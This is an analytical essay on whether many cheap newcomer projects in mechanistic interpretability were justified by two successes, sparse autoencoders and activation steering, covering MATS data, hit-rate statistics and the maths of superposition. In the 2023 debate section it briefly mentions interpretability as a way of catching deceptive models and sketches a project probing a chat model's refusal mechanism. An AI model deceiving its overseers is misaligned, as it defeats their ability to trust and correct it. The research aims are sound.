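# The hits-based case for broad newcomer research in interpretability

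## The newcomer projects and the argument made for them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and the computations they carry out. A network gets its abilities from training, a long series of small automatic adjustments to its parameters, so nobody has written down how it does its task. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who has done a great deal to bring new people into the field, compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program, which means trying to recover readable source code from a file of machine instructions. He also called the question of how to define the field "annoyingly fuzzy".

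Between 2022 and 2024, many people with little or no earlier work in the field, often students or people changing careers, tried interpretability research. Their projects were short and cheap, and most had little lasting effect. However, two lines of work that people associate with these projects became central to the field. One is sparse dictionary learning, whose usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it runs) as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The other is activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector, the steering vector, to its activations.

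The hits-based case for the newcomers' work is that these two successes were valuable enough to justify all the rest of it. The phrase comes from "hits-based giving", Holden Karnofsky's name for philanthropy that accepts many failures for the sake of a few hits, which are successes large enough to make up for them.

### Why beginners could start

Interpretability researchers can study a small model that somebody else has trained, so they don't need the data centre required to train a leading AI model. In these years they often studied GPT-2 Small, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019 that is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3. Experiments on a model of that size can finish in minutes, so a beginner with a wrong idea finds out quickly. Nanda also made much of what a beginner needed freely available: a glossary, video tutorials, and TransformerLens, a code library for reading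 and altering the internal values of GPT-style models.

There was a scientific reason to think small models were worth studying. Researchers at Anthropic, including Nanda, had studied toy language models with only two layers and found a mechanism they named the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. The researchers then found such heads in every transformer (the standard design of language models) they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. On AXRP, Nanda cited this as the main evidence that findings carry over from small models to large ones, and added that there was not much other data.

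### The routes in

At the end of 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 open problems for people new to the field, graded by difficulty. An A problem should take a beginner who had learned the basics a few days to two weeks, a B problem several weeks or more, and a C problem might fill a two- or three-month internship. The D problems were ambitious and only roughly sketched. The topics ranged from circuits in toy language models to image classifiers and game-playing agents. Nanda starred the problems he found exciting, which he said was a matter of taste. Jay Bailey then turned the list into a sortable table, the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, partly to help people find collaborators and avoid duplicating each other's work.

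The best documented route is MATS, formerly SERI MATS, a mentored research programme for people entering AI safety. In the winter of 2023–24 it accepted 63 of 429 applicants, and 37% of the scholars' final talks were on mechanistic interpretability. Applicants to Nanda's own stream spent about ten hours on a small open problem and sent him their work. Thirty people entered a month of remote training that finished with a two-week sprint in pairs, and ten of them went on to about ten weeks of research in Berkeley.

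Other people skipped the programmes and did weekend projects at hackathons. Anyone could post results on LessWrong, a public forum where many AI safety researchers publish informally and readers' comments take the place of peer review.

A newcomer project is a short interpretability project led by someone with little prior research in the field, working alone, at a hackathon or in a mentored programme. Typically one or two people worked for between a weekend and three months, using a small model and little computing power. At MATS, the median scholar also had two hours of a mentor's time each week. Projects produced a forum post or, if they went well, a paper. Papers were harder to produce, and when that winter's MATS programme ended, more than 60% of the scholars still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career.

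Many newcomers already have technical training. In a May 2023 post, MATS described its median scholar as a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and said only 10% were undergraduates. In one of the better projects, from one of Nanda's MATS rounds, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing studied a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. They argued that its role is "copy suppression": when earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head makes that word less likely. Nanda reported in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 written debate by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, that this account explained 77% of what the head contributes, or 30–40% in a more specific version.

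Nobody seems to have counted the newcomer projects, but the field has certainly grown. In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the host said it had grown from "probably a handful" of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. The newcomers' institutions have also become part of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT, and one affiliated with MATS. Its first two authors come from Apollo Research, which MATS lists among the organisations its alumni started.

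### The argument and where its parts come from

No single author seems to have made the whole hits-based case in print. Its parts lie scattered through interviews, programme reports and forum debates, and the chain that joins them is a reconstruction:

1. Returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of projects produces a large share of the total value.
2. Nobody can pick the hits in advance.
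3. The projects were cheap.
4. At least two hits, sparse dictionary learning and activation steering, came from them.
5. Those hits are worth more than the whole effort cost.

MATS comes closest to stating the first premise. In explaining its admissions for winter 2023–24, it said that applicants' expected impact was long-tailed, with most of the programme's value coming from the most promising few. That claim is about people, and extending it to projects is this report's reconstruction. MATS also concluded that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, which fits poorly with a case for breadth. Heavy tails alone do not favour funding broadly, because a funder who can identify the people in the tail should fund only them.

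The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise. The best source for it is Nanda, who said on AXRP that it can be a mistake to be "too goal-directed" in basic science, and that he expected much of the work to prove useful in ways nobody had foreseen. He was speaking about interpretability in general, and the application to beginners' projects is again a reconstruction. MATS made a similar point about people, writing that two months is sometimes too short to tell who is truly promising, which is why it runs a four-month extension. Nanda's list of 200 problems is also a small piece of evidence for the premise. In July 2024 he added a note that he no longer recommended the list, partly because it does not discuss sparse autoencoders at all, though by then he thought them one of the more interesting areas. The list does have a category for superposition, the way networks seem to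 pack more features into their activations than they have dimensions, which is the difficulty that sparse autoencoders are supposed to overcome. This is only one case, but it matters because few people were better placed than Nanda to predict which areas would become interesting.

Nanda's own estimates of days or weeks per problem support the third premise, as does his assurance that beginners need little computing power. Those estimates leave out mentors' time, which MATS considered its limiting constraint. A project that cost little money could still take many hours from the few people able to supervise it.

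The fourth premise is historical, and the evidence for it is uneven. When MATS asked its mentors to name the biggest thing that would not have happened without their mentoring, one answered "the whole line of steering vectors", along with earlier work on a maze-solving network. This is explicit testimony, though from an interested party. For sparse autoencoders, the premise is inferred from who wrote the early posts and papers.

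The fifth premise has no source. The closest thing to an explicit comparison of benefits and downsides is the claim in the same MATS post that one more median scholar in AI safety is worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, who work on making AI more powerful. MATS was responding to a different worry, that its training might speed up AI development, and it gave only a brief reason for the ratio. Nobody in these sources has tried to work out whether two successful methods outweigh several years of mostly forgotten projects.

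### A test for the argument

The sum can at least be written down. Per project, breadth was worthwhile if

**p·k·V + t > a + n**

with every quantity in the same unit, for instance weeks of a competent researcher's work.

p is the chance that a project turns out to be a hit, and V is the value of a hit, meaning how much better the method does a job than the alternatives. Adoption by other researchers is at most a clue to how useful the method is. Any harm the method does should be subtracted from V. Nanda told AXRP that his strongest guess at how his work might do harm was that insights into networks would help people build more powerful ones, and he mentioned a new architecture that induction heads might have inspired.

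The counterfactual share, k, is the fraction of a hit's value that would have been missing without the newcomer projects. If a well-staffed laboratory would have published the same method a year later, the newcomers can claim only the value of having it a year early.

The term t covers whatever else a project yields, such as training for the person who did it and small findings. Two terms count against the project. The opportunity cost, a, is the value of the best other thing the same people, mentors and money could have done. The noise cost, n, is the time other researchers lose to weak or mistaken results. Critics had raised something like n by 2023. The MATS post lists, among other complaints, that programmes like MATS dilute the field's thinking with naive or overly deferential views.

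Rearranging the test shows that V, the value of a hit, must exceed (a + n − t) / (p·k). As an invented example, suppose people ran 500 projects and two were hits, so p is 0.004, and the average project took ten more researcher-weeks in a and n than it gave back in t. If half of each hit's value depended on the newcomers, V would have to exceed 10 / (0.004 × 0.5), or 5,000 researcher-weeks, roughly a century of one person's work. If only a tenth depended on them, V would have to exceed 25,000 weeks. A method that a whole field uses for years might be worth more than 5,000 weeks. Reaching 25,000 is much harder, though the two cases differ only in how much of the method's value would have come without the newcomers.

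If t is larger than a + n, the training alone makes the project worthwhile, whether or not it produces a hit. Much of what supporters say is a defence of this kind. Nanda told readers of his list that a project that flopped but taught them something was still a big win, and MATS counts alumni who go back to industry or academia as successes if they pick up skills for later safety work. This defence may well be right, but it justifies the projects as training and doesn't depend on the two famous discoveries.

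The test also uses averages, which can make breadth look more valuable than it is. Suppose that both hits came from people so strong that any programme would have admitted them. The average p would then look respectable, even though p was close to zero for the additional projects that made the effort broad.

Nanda's view of the stakes has since shifted. Wiblin, introducing the 2025 interview, described a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". These phrases describe the whole field rather than single projects, but a supporter who takes that view can no longer rely on V being enormous.

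### The 2023 dialogue

In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues published a written debate about the question on LessWrong. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were the two sceptics, and Nanda took the other side.

Greenblatt thought that current work was not useful and explained too little of what models do, and he saw no convincing account of how it would eventually solve problems such as catching a deceptive model. He still called the field "a reasonable bet" for some resources. He wrote that very speculative bets can be well worth making even when "all we have to go on are vibes". He was content to support the work before it could compete with other methods, so long as somebody eventually compared them.

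Nanda granted that the field was not yet useful for anything outside itself, though he hesitated to call it "very far" from useful. He wondered whether the real disagreement was about theories of change. Do researchers need a worked-out chain of reasoning from the final goal back to the present experiment, or is it enough that the work seems promising and reality will give some feedback? Shlegeris replied that he did not demand such a chain, but he wanted either empirical grounding or a clear argument for why the research will eventually be useful, and work with neither concerned him. He thought the easiest way for research to be empirically grounded was to be useful for some task and get better at it over time.

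Nanda wanted projects for what he called his "new army of MATS scholars", and Shlegeris told him that they should either do something immediately useful or test the field's most ambitious hopes, rather than extend mediocre results to bigger models. Shlegeris's condition is compatible with the second premise, since a funder can back many projects without knowing which will succeed. But the funder needs to be able to tell afterwards which ones did, and without a task or an argument to measure them against, it is hard to distinguish a hit from a fashionable failure.

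Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Nanda could not agree on what counts as success even for a single component. They discussed a measure that first replaces the component's output with its average, which makes the model worse at predicting text, and then substitutes the output implied by the explanation. The score is the share of the lost performance that this recovers. For induction heads, the field's showpiece, Shlegeris guessed that the simple textbook explanation would recover 10–20%, and Greenblatt thought that was about right, based on Redwood's experiments. Shlegeris was also dissatisfied with copy suppression, because 30–40% was not a complete explanation and the real standard might be "many nines of reliability". He wanted a higher standard because GPT-2 Small already gets most of the way to GPT-4 on this measure, so an explanation can score well and miss everything that makes the stronger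 model strong. Nanda conceded the point about the measure, but suggested that the gap between the two models might be large on particular narrow prompts. He also thought that better sparse autoencoders might remove some of the messiness, but said he would be surprised if they reached the precision Shlegeris wanted.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* ends with the participants regretting that they had reached neither a consensus nor a crux, a point on which one side would change its mind. But they had sketched a project for a MATS scholar on why a chat model refuses some requests. The scholar would find the components that matter for refusal in LLaMA 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, train sparse autoencoders on them and hope that the features made sense. The plan jokingly listed its last two steps as "????" and "Profit". One participant proposed a stricter measure of success,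 which was to use the explanation to write requests that look entirely innocent but that the model refuses. A week later, Andy Arditi posted his first experiments on refusal in the same model.

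## Uneven returns and whether successes can be predicted

Karnofsky made his case for hits-based giving in 2016 at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. He started from expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He compared two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he counted them as equally promising, even though the second will probably fail.

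He then argued that the best grants are often risky. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which people commonly credit with saving more than a billion lives. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well. However, Karnofsky chose these cases because they succeeded. Peter Hurford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, worried that the success stories about hits-based strategies might be "mere survivorship bias", which means judging a strategy only by its successes. He added that a funder who selects badly ends up giving at random and gets roughly the average result, however good the top 1% is.

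Karnofsky wanted the funder to choose grants carefully rather than at random, by asking how important a problem is, whether others neglect it and whether anyone can make progress on it, and by imagining both the best and the worst plausible outcome. Above all, he wanted the funder to understand the subject deeply or have good reason to trust someone who did. In his ideal grant, a staff member who knows a cause thoroughly is excited about a person whose unusual approach few others appreciate.

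The funder's current web page, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, keeps the two-grant example but uses it more cautiously. Its staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and consider this a practical reason to prefer safer grants even when their estimates favor a risky one. They don't fund a project if they are unsure what success would look like, they want the worst case to be acceptable, and they record forecasts and check them later. They also look for strong track records, and say one of their most consistent findings is that "past performance predicts future results".

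Newcomer projects meet these conditions only in part. Their supporters thought the problem important, and few people were working on it in 2022. A project in Nanda's MATS stream had the backing of a well-informed judge, though a weekend hackathon project might not have. Each project cost very little compared with a $1 million grant. But newcomers have no track record almost by definition, and in the 2023 debate, even experienced researchers could not agree on what success would look like. They also often worked on ideas from somebody else's list. By contrast, one of the funder's own hits came from backing an established researcher with a strange idea. David Baker was already a leader in his field in 2017, when the funder began supporting his work on protein design with machine learning, which was then unproven. He shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024.

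### What more projects buy

Suppose that each project has a 1% chance of being a hit, independently of the others. The chance that N projects all miss is 0.99^N, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for 100 projects and 87% for 200. The second hundred projects take as many resources as the first but add little more than a third as much to the chance of at least one hit.

This matters if the field needs only one good method and a second would do the same job. If additional hits are also useful, what matters is the expected number of hits, N × 0.01. Doubling the number of projects then doubles the expected number of hits, at least until people run out of projects as good as the earlier ones.

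Hits also differ in size. Very uneven returns are often described by a Pareto tail, in which the chance that a project is worth more than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. A smaller α means a more extreme tail. The best of N projects is typically worth about as much as the value that one project in N exceeds, and setting 1/x^α equal to 1/N gives x = N^(1/α). Doubling the best result therefore takes about twice as many projects at α = 1, four times as many at α = 2, and eight times as many at α = 3.

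The exponent also determines how much of the total value comes from a few hits. In a Pareto distribution with α above 1, the top fraction q of projects holds a share q^(1−1/α) of the total value. In the earlier invented example of two hits among 500 projects, q is 0.004. At α = 2, the two hits hold about 6% of the value. The whole effort might still be worthwhile, but mostly because of the other 498 projects. For the two hits to hold half of the value, α would have to be about 1.14. The hits-based case therefore needs to assume tails much heavier than those at α = 2, not just that returns are heavy-tailed.

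Nobody seems to have measured α for interpretability projects. The closest well-measured quantity is citations. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) found that the number of citations a physics paper gathers in ten years fits a log-normal curve, meaning that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. A log-normal tail eventually becomes thinner than any Pareto tail. On the fitted curve, the top 0.4% of papers would collect only about 5% of all citations, and going from 100 papers to 400 would raise the typical citation count of the best paper by about 65%. Citations may well understate how uneven the real value is, since a paper that founds a method can be worth far more than its citations suggest. But supporters of the hits-based case need to argue for that, because citation counts like these are not uneven enough to make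 the case.

These calculations also assume the projects are independent, but projects from the same problem list or mentor are not. Suppose a list has a 10% chance of covering a productive research area. If it does, each project on it has a 10% chance of a hit; otherwise, none has any chance. Each project still has a 1% chance overall, and 100 projects still produce one hit on average. But the chance of at least one hit falls from 63% to 10%, and another 100 projects from the same list barely change it. Spreading the original 100 projects evenly over ten unrelated lists of this kind would raise the chance to about 49%.

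Many newcomers used the same model, code library and problem list, so the number of projects is a poor measure of breadth, and the number of separate research ideas is a better one. There was at least some variety. The MATS research page highlights an early paper on sparse autoencoders and another on activation steering, which have no authors in common.

### Can anyone pick the winners?

Breadth is wasteful if good judges can recognise the hits beforehand, and researchers have studied in other sciences whether they can.

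Sinatra and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists whose publications spanned at least 20 years, and found that each one's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any paper in between. When they shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, they could not tell the shuffled careers from the real ones. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won his for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern for film directors, musicians and others.

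This "random-impact rule" has exceptions. According to *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), Nobel laureates' most cited papers come close together more often than they would by chance. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirms the rule for a large population of scientists but finds that it fails for American-style tenure-track careers when those careers are aligned by tenure date.

The rule is encouraging for people who back beginners, since a first paper is as likely as any other to be its author's best. But it only compares papers by the same person, so it doesn't account for differences between people. Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as Q × p, where p is the luck of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is a personal factor that stays roughly constant through a career. In their fitted model, luck accounts for about four fifths of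 the variance in the logarithm of citations and Q for the other fifth.

That fifth matters a great deal for the best results. A physicist with a Q of about 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect the best one to reach 30 citations. A physicist with a Q of 10 can expect the best of 100 papers to reach 250. Doubling the number of papers adds seven citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's. More attempts therefore help mainly when strong researchers make them, which counts against breadth if a programme can identify those researchers.

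Publications do little to identify high-Q researchers at the start of a career. The error in estimating Q drops below 10% only after about 20 papers, and a newcomer typically has one or none. Sinatra and colleagues also warn that their data leave out young scientists who published a few papers and quit. Many newcomers to interpretability were in that position, so the model may not describe them well.

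Conference reviewers have an easier job than admissions panels, because they can read the finished paper. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they compared the reviewers' scores for 414 accepted papers with the citations those papers had since received, and found a correlation of 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores did correlate with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

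Later conferences show similar results. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) gives correlations of 0.09 to 0.10 for papers accepted at NeurIPS between 2021 and 2023. For ICLR 2020, another large machine learning conference, *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) gives 0.46 over all submissions, but only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. It attributes the higher overall figure to acceptance itself, which brings a paper attention and therefore citations. The low correlations partly reflect the method, because accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Even so, they make it hard to believe that a panel could pick out the future hits among decent proposals for projects that haven't started.

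If judges can spot weak work but not outstanding work, the sensible policy is to turn away clearly weak applicants and spread support across everyone else. The ten-hour research task that Nanda set his MATS applicants is a filter of this kind. An open hackathon has no filter, and the evidence from peer review doesn't support going that far.

The most direct evidence for many small bets comes from research grants. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) studied 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution who had grants from the national science council. It modelled a researcher's impact as a·F^b, where F is funding. When b is below 1, each extra dollar adds less impact than the last, and many small grants achieve more than a few large ones. Most of the estimates of b were below 1, though many were too imprecise to rule out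 1, and the estimate for chemists' total citations was 1.14. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers.

Fortin and Currie then compared one well-funded researcher with a random pair who each had half as much money. The well-funded researcher's best article received 14% fewer citations on average than the pair's best, and the pair's count of highly cited articles was 20% higher. Researchers whose grants grew did not increase their impact on average, so Fortin and Currie found no evidence that review panels can pick future high performers.

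These results support breadth among people who are already researchers. All 374 researchers held university posts, and the grants paid for their supplies, students and field work. A newcomer would first have to use the grant to become a researcher. Impact in the first four-year period was the best predictor of impact in the second, and newcomers lack that kind of track record. The council also did not assign its grants at random, so the researchers with large grants may have differed from the others in ways the data don't show.

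Other work gives some reasons to concentrate money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists several, including the very uneven output of scientists, the predictive value of past performance and the cost of shared facilities. Facility costs hardly apply to experiments on GPT-2 Small. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* describes the evidence on grant size as fairly limited, but reports signs that a research group needs about five to eight members to work well. Newcomer teams were usually smaller than that. A programme that houses dozens of them together may make up for their size. MATS alumni were more likely to count their peers (82%) than their mentors (72%) as a large part of the programme's value.

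### What MATS has published about its results

The best available figures on how newcomers' projects turned out come from MATS, which has surveyed its alumni. The figures cover all of MATS's research tracks, so they are only a rough guide to interpretability.

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. Alumni who had published may have been more likely to reply. If none of those who didn't reply had published, the true share would be about 31%.

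Thirty-six scholars stayed on for an extension from April to July 2024. MATS reports that about 75% of them published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. It also reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but in one place this is a share of those who published and in another a share of the whole group. On the first reading, only about 43% of the group had such a paper and the median scholar had none. On the second, the median scholar had at least one. MATS had chosen these 36 from 50 applicants, partly for the quality of their research plans, so the rise from 68% to 75% isn't evidence that newcomers were getting better.

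A high publication rate is not the same as a high hit rate. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and more than 7,400 citations, or about one paper for every three fellows and about 50 citations per paper. MATS gives only totals, not the citations for each paper, so these figures don't show how uneven the results were.

MATS also reported an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each and that fewer than 38 had at least 38. This only loosely limits the distribution. If the totals are exact, the two most cited papers could have anywhere from 2% of all the citations, which would mean there were no real hits, to 82%. MATS could settle this by publishing the number of citations for each paper.

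There also seem to be no published figures on how well MATS applications predicted later work. MATS could compare its ratings of applicants with what they later published. Comparing only admitted scholars would have the same weakness as the studies of accepted conference papers, because MATS had already rejected the applicants with low ratings.

### The missing denominator

A hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of projects. For interpretability newcomers, people have identified the hits in hindsight, but nobody has counted the projects. This makes the rate look better than it is. Suppose ten fields each run 100 beginner projects, and every project has a 0.1% chance of being a hit. There is a 63% chance that at least one field gets a hit. If people then write only about a lucky field where one project in 100 succeeded, they will overestimate the chance of a hit tenfold. Interpretability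 may be such a field. The hits-based case for it is interesting only because two methods became famous, and nobody is making the same case for fields where beginners found nothing.

Hurford wanted to solve this problem for philanthropy. He proposed taking the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, adding up the value of their greatest successes and dividing the total by all the money they had spent. He offered $1,500, later $2,000, to anyone who would do the work. In August 2017 he reported that the project was not feasible because most foundations had no public digital grant records, and the others' records usually began after 2000.

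A count would be easier in interpretability, because so much of the work is public and recent. It could begin with lists made before anyone knew the results, such as the scholars MATS accepted, the entries to each hackathon and the problems readers claimed on Bailey's spreadsheet, and then add interpretability posts on LessWrong by first-time authors. MATS's page of highlighted papers names the fellows on each paper, so it would help in counting successes, but it can't be used to count attempts because it leaves out failed projects. Its dates would also need checking, since in early October 2026 some entries were dated November and December of that year.

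Abandoned projects are the hardest to find. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. The same method can estimate the total number of projects from two incomplete lists. If one list has 200 projects, the other has 150 and 60 appear on both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60, or 500. But the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a project more or less likely to be on the other. Projects that people dropped quietly are likely to be missing from both, so the estimate would probably be too low. A survey asking former newcomers about everything they had started would find some of these projects.

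Whoever does the count should define a hit before looking at the results. Another useful safeguard, from the revised plan for Hurford's study, is to shuffle the grants and hide who made them before anyone judges their impact. Interpretability researchers judging papers this way would recognise the famous ones, but they could still rate the rest without knowing who wrote them.

Even if the count were perfect, the hit rate would be very uncertain because it rests on only two hits. Two hits among 500 projects give a rate of 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The value a hit needs to make up for the other projects would vary by the same factor of about thirty.

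Testing whether successes can be predicted would be easier than measuring the hit rate. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 rejected papers by searching for similar titles by the same lead author. MATS turned away 366 applicants in the winter of 2023–24, and someone with its records could look up what those applicants published afterwards. If applicants who narrowly missed a place did work as good as those who narrowly got one, that would suggest the selectors could not predict which of them would do better work. The programme's help to those it admitted would complicate the comparison, however.

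## How sparse dictionary learning and activation steering began

The public record of both methods shows who published each idea, when, and where they worked at the time.

### More features than neurons

An artificial neuron outputs a single number, and interpretability would be much easier if each neuron's number had one meaning. Some neurons do have one meaning; for example, a neuron in an image classifier may fire only when the picture contains a dog's snout. But many others, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

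The usual explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about law". Networks seem to represent each feature as a direction in the space of their activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but if the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, though with some interference. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

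In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. The sixteen researchers, from Anthropic and Harvard, acknowledged that earlier interpretability papers had speculated about the idea, but they knew of no earlier clear demonstration.

Their basic network receives a list x of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tries to recover the original with

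**x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)**

W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, and errors on more important features count more.

They gave one such network five features and only two hidden numbers to store them in. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

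Trigonometry explains why the pentagon works. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If one feature is active with strength 1 and all directions have length 1, the network's readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings. An offset of −0.31 removes the false readings on the neighbours and leaves 0.69 for the real feature, which larger weights can bring back up to 1. If two neighbours are active together, however, each inflates the other's reading, an error that is tolerable only because it is rare.

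Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They trained a 40-neuron network to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and when the features were sparse enough, every neuron became highly polysemantic. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers still use the toy model, for instance in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which treats all features as equally important.

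"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) set out three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, search an ordinary model for its feature directions after training, or combine the two. Elhage and colleagues called the search a "relatively standard" sparse coding problem, which means finding a set of directions such that each data point is a sum of only a few of them. They also expected it to be a major engineering challenge, because the data for a very large language model might cover millions of neurons and billions of words, and there might be a thousand times as many features as neurons.

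### Dictionary learning in 2021

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) had tried this kind of search on a language model eighteen months earlier, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They worked at Facebook AI Research, Berkeley and New York University, and included Bruno Olshausen, whose work with David Field in the 1990s is a standard reference for sparse coding.

Others had already split word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for words, into simpler parts. In one such split, the vector for "apple" was 0.09 of a "dessert" direction, 0.11 of "organism", 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile & IT" and 0.42 of everything else. Yun and colleagues did the same with the activations inside BERT, a twelve-layer language model, where the vector for a word also depends on the sentence around it. They wrote each activation vector as

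**x = Φα + ε**

The columns of Φ are the dictionary, α is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero and never negative, and ε is a small error. Using one dictionary for all the layers made it possible to follow a feature as it developed through the model.

At the input, one dictionary entry responded to "left" in every sense, but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "he left the house". Yun and colleagues tested whether this entry's coefficient alone could distinguish the verb from other uses of "left" in a hand-labelled corpus. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech and 94.1% for a standard tagger. The comparison favours the dictionary because it covers one word chosen for its clear result, while the taggers have to handle every word. Other entries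 responded to less expected patterns, such as strings of adjectives and conversions like "56 inches (140 cm)".

The central idea of the later work was therefore in print by March 2021. But Yun and colleagues' method had to solve a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector to find its coefficients, which is slow for billions of vectors.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one quick calculation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a particularly simple version. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients c:

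**c = ReLU(Mx + b)**

Each row of the matrix M is one dictionary direction, and there are usually more rows than x has numbers. The second half, the decoder, adds the directions back together in those proportions to produce a reconstruction x̂:

**x̂ = Mᵀc**

Training adjusts M and b to make the following loss as small as possible:

**loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁**

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses. A larger α produces fewer active features and a worse copy. Each dictionary direction must have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

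Here is an invented example with activations of only two numbers and a dictionary of three directions, spaced 120° apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose the first feature is active with strength 2, so x = (2, 0), and b is zero. The encoder multiplies x by each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into c = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which equals x. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

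The three directions add up to zero, so the coefficients (3, 1, 1) would also give a perfect copy, with the same reconstruction error of zero. But this second description has a higher penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so training favours the first, which uses one feature instead of three.

The penalty also tends to make sparse autoencoders underestimate how strongly features are active. For example, lowering the coefficient from 2 to 1.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the total loss falls slightly.

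The calculation can fail when several features are active. If the first has strength 2 and the second has strength 1, then x = (1.5, 0.866). The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so it misses the second feature and underestimates the first. The squared error is 0.75. A slower search could find the correct coefficients, but the autoencoder makes only one pass and depends on such overlaps being rare. In a real model, with hundreds of dimensions, most directions overlap far less than these three.

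### The interim report

In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* on LessWrong. All three worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They called their results preliminary and said they were sharing them early so that others could start extracting features as soon as possible.

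They first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew which features it should find. The features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and each of the roughly 15 million data points was a sum of about five of them on average. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and made some tend to occur together. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the data points alone.

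Sharkey, Braun and Millidge scored the result by matching each true direction with the most similar learned one and averaging the similarities, so a perfect score was 1. The autoencoders recovered the true directions almost completely, even with dictionaries up to about eight times larger than necessary. The L1 penalty worked over roughly a tenfold range. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an autoencoder might copy the data well using the wrong directions. Others they had asked were also unsure.

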